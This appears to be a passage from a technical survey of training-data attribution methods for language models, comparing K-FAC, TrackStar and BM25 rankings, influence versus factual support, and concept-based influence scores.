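Many of the top-ranked sentences that lacked a grammatical property contained something related to it. For "The boy hurt himself", one such sentence might be "The boy hurt his knee", where "his" also has to agree with "boy". For negative polarity items, some contained a negation but no word like "anymore". As the training data grew, the top ten contained fewer reflexive sentences and more with related constructions.

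Even the sentences that contained the property usually shared a specific word with the query. With the largest model, 96% of the reflexive sentences that K-FAC found used the same pronoun as the query, and 79% of the sentences with negative polarity items used the same item. For example, a query with "at all" mostly returned sentences with "at all" and only sometimes ones with "ever". This could mean that the scores depend on wording, or that the model learns how to use each word largely from examples of that word.

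For facts, the researchers sorted K-FAC's top ten sentences from Wikipedia into overlapping groups:

- 66% contained only one of the two names.
- 19% contained both names.
- 22% had no main verb, as in "Buenos Aires, October 23."
- 4% to 9% stated the same relation with a different answer, such as "capital of" with "Germany".
- 2% to 13% contained the wording of the relation but neither name.

The fragments probably rank high because of the rescaling. In a fragment of a few words, one name can account for much of the gradient, and rescaling then gives the fragment the same total weight as a full sentence.

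Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that the influential examples are relevant on average, even when they lack the property itself. They judged this by looking at the sentences, without removing the related constructions to see whether the model got worse. Other experiments they cite give conflicting results on whether such indirect evidence is enough. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" and found that models still learned the pattern from related ones. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba and colleagues (2024) inserted made-up words into training text and found that models learned from direct examples of a rule but failed to generalise from indirect ones.

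Chang and colleagues found a similar mixture with TrackStar on their much larger model. For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top ten passages supported the answer, and another 40% matched at least part of one name. Some of the others had an understandable connection to the query. For "Disneyland is named after", the top passage was about Gerlaw City being named after Robert Gerlaw. For a question about a poet's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes "Dutch" a good guess.

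### Are the methods failing, or does influence differ from support?

If the model learned a fact from the sentences that state it, a method that ranks those sentences low has failed. But if the answer depends more on other text, the low rank is correct. Training the model on the examples could help distinguish these explanations. If the methods are failing, training on sentences that state the fact should raise the answer's probability more than training on the examples the methods choose.

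Chang and colleagues tested this with one extra training step on each example. The table compares TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, which matches texts by meaning. "Support" is the percentage of facts for which the ten highest-ranked examples included a supporting passage. "Change" is the average change in the probability of the correct answer after the extra training step.

| Examples | Support, Wikipedia sentences | Change | Support, pretraining corpus | Change |
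|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.3 | +0.41% | 84.5 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 79.4 | +0.31% | 82.6 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 49.6 | +0.90% | 51.5 | +2.11% |
| Known supporting sentences | – | +0.52% | – | – |

TrackStar found support less often than BM25, but its examples changed the answer more than twice as much. They also had a larger effect than sentences already known to state the fact. Even with a single example per fact, TrackStar's choices raised the probability by 1.90%, compared with 0.89% for the known supporting sentences, so the difference wasn't just because most facts have only a few such sentences.

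This is good evidence that influence and support differ, but saturation could account for some of the gap, because it lowers the effect of sentences that have already taught the fact. The results partly fit this explanation. On facts the model got wrong, TrackStar's examples raised the probability by 1.42%, compared with 1.10% for known supporting sentences. On facts it got right, the figures were 0.69% and 0.32%, a much larger relative gap. But TrackStar's advantage over BM25 was about the same in both groups, so saturation doesn't explain everything.

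Retraining avoids this problem. In the removal test by Yu and colleagues, deleting the examples selected with BM25 did half as much harm as deleting those selected with the original EK-FAC score. This also suggests the most influential examples aren't simply those that best match the fact, although the test used a small fine-tuned model.

Berdoz and colleagues found the opposite order for BM25 and TrackStar on their small Wikipedia model. TrackStar did hardly better than random examples, so it probably failed on this model. The test used only 25 queries and left out TrackStar's query-specific correction. An example with the same wording can also be a real cause. When the model wrote that ancient Rome was "centered on the city of Rome", their own method's top example contained that exact phrase.

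Other evidence shows that the methods sometimes fail. For the prompt "Cadillac was formed in the city of", TrackStar's top passage advertised a podcast about comics. In a simpler version of the method, rescaling gradients to length 1 raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.064 to 0.266 and the effect of a training step from 0.35% to 0.65%. Both measures improved, so some of the examples that were replaced must have been neither supportive nor especially influential. In the benchmark of invented facts, only certain documents could have taught the model each fact. Changing the loss and the way token scores are combined recovered many of these documents that the original scores had missed.

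The factual experiment by Sindlinger and colleagues can't separate the two explanations cleanly. For less common names, they removed sentences with one name as well as sentences with both, because Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting History*, had found that removing only the sentences with both names didn't fully stop a model from learning a fact. Removing either kind could have caused the model to lose the fact. But they counted a top-ranked sentence as a success only if it contained both names, so a sentence with one name may have been a real cause and still counted as a miss. A clearer test would remove the two kinds separately, in equal numbers, and compare the effects.

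One result suggests that the scores reflect more than wording. In nearly every comparison, the top ten examples contained the property more often for queries that the model had learned from the removed sentences than for other queries. Both groups of queries came from the same tests, so wording alone wouldn't obviously produce this difference. The difference was small for reflexive pronouns and wh-island effects.

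The gap between influence and support may also shrink as models improve. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's top examples stated the relevant fact more often for larger models and later in training, but even for their largest model, many influential examples didn't state it.

### Measuring influence on a concept

Part of the problem may be the choice of output to explain. The loss on an answer depends on all of its words, including those unrelated to the analyst's question. Suppose a model recommends a reckless investment in a long answer about pensions. Ordinary documents about pensions could get high scores because training on them made most of the answer more likely, even if they did not contribute to the reckless advice.

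According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Concept Influence* that scores based on the loss favoured examples connected to generic concepts in the query, while measuring influence on a chosen concept identified examples of the target trait more directly.

The influence formula allows this change because the query's loss enters it only through a gradient. Let φ be any differentiable measure of the model's behaviour, such as how strongly a concept is present. Then

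change in φ after removing example z ≈ (1/n) ∇φ(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

If φ measures the strength of a trait, a negative result means that the training example strengthened the trait. The loss on the training example is still the ordinary one, because the model minimised that loss in training.

Contrasting correct and incorrect sentences is a simple version of the same idea, where φ is the difference between two losses. This contrast requires a suitable incorrect sentence, while a concept-based score requires a reliable measure of the concept. If that measure also responds to the topic of pensions, pension documents could rank high again. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest trying the concept-based score in their controlled setting, where researchers could check whether it finds the sentences the model needed.
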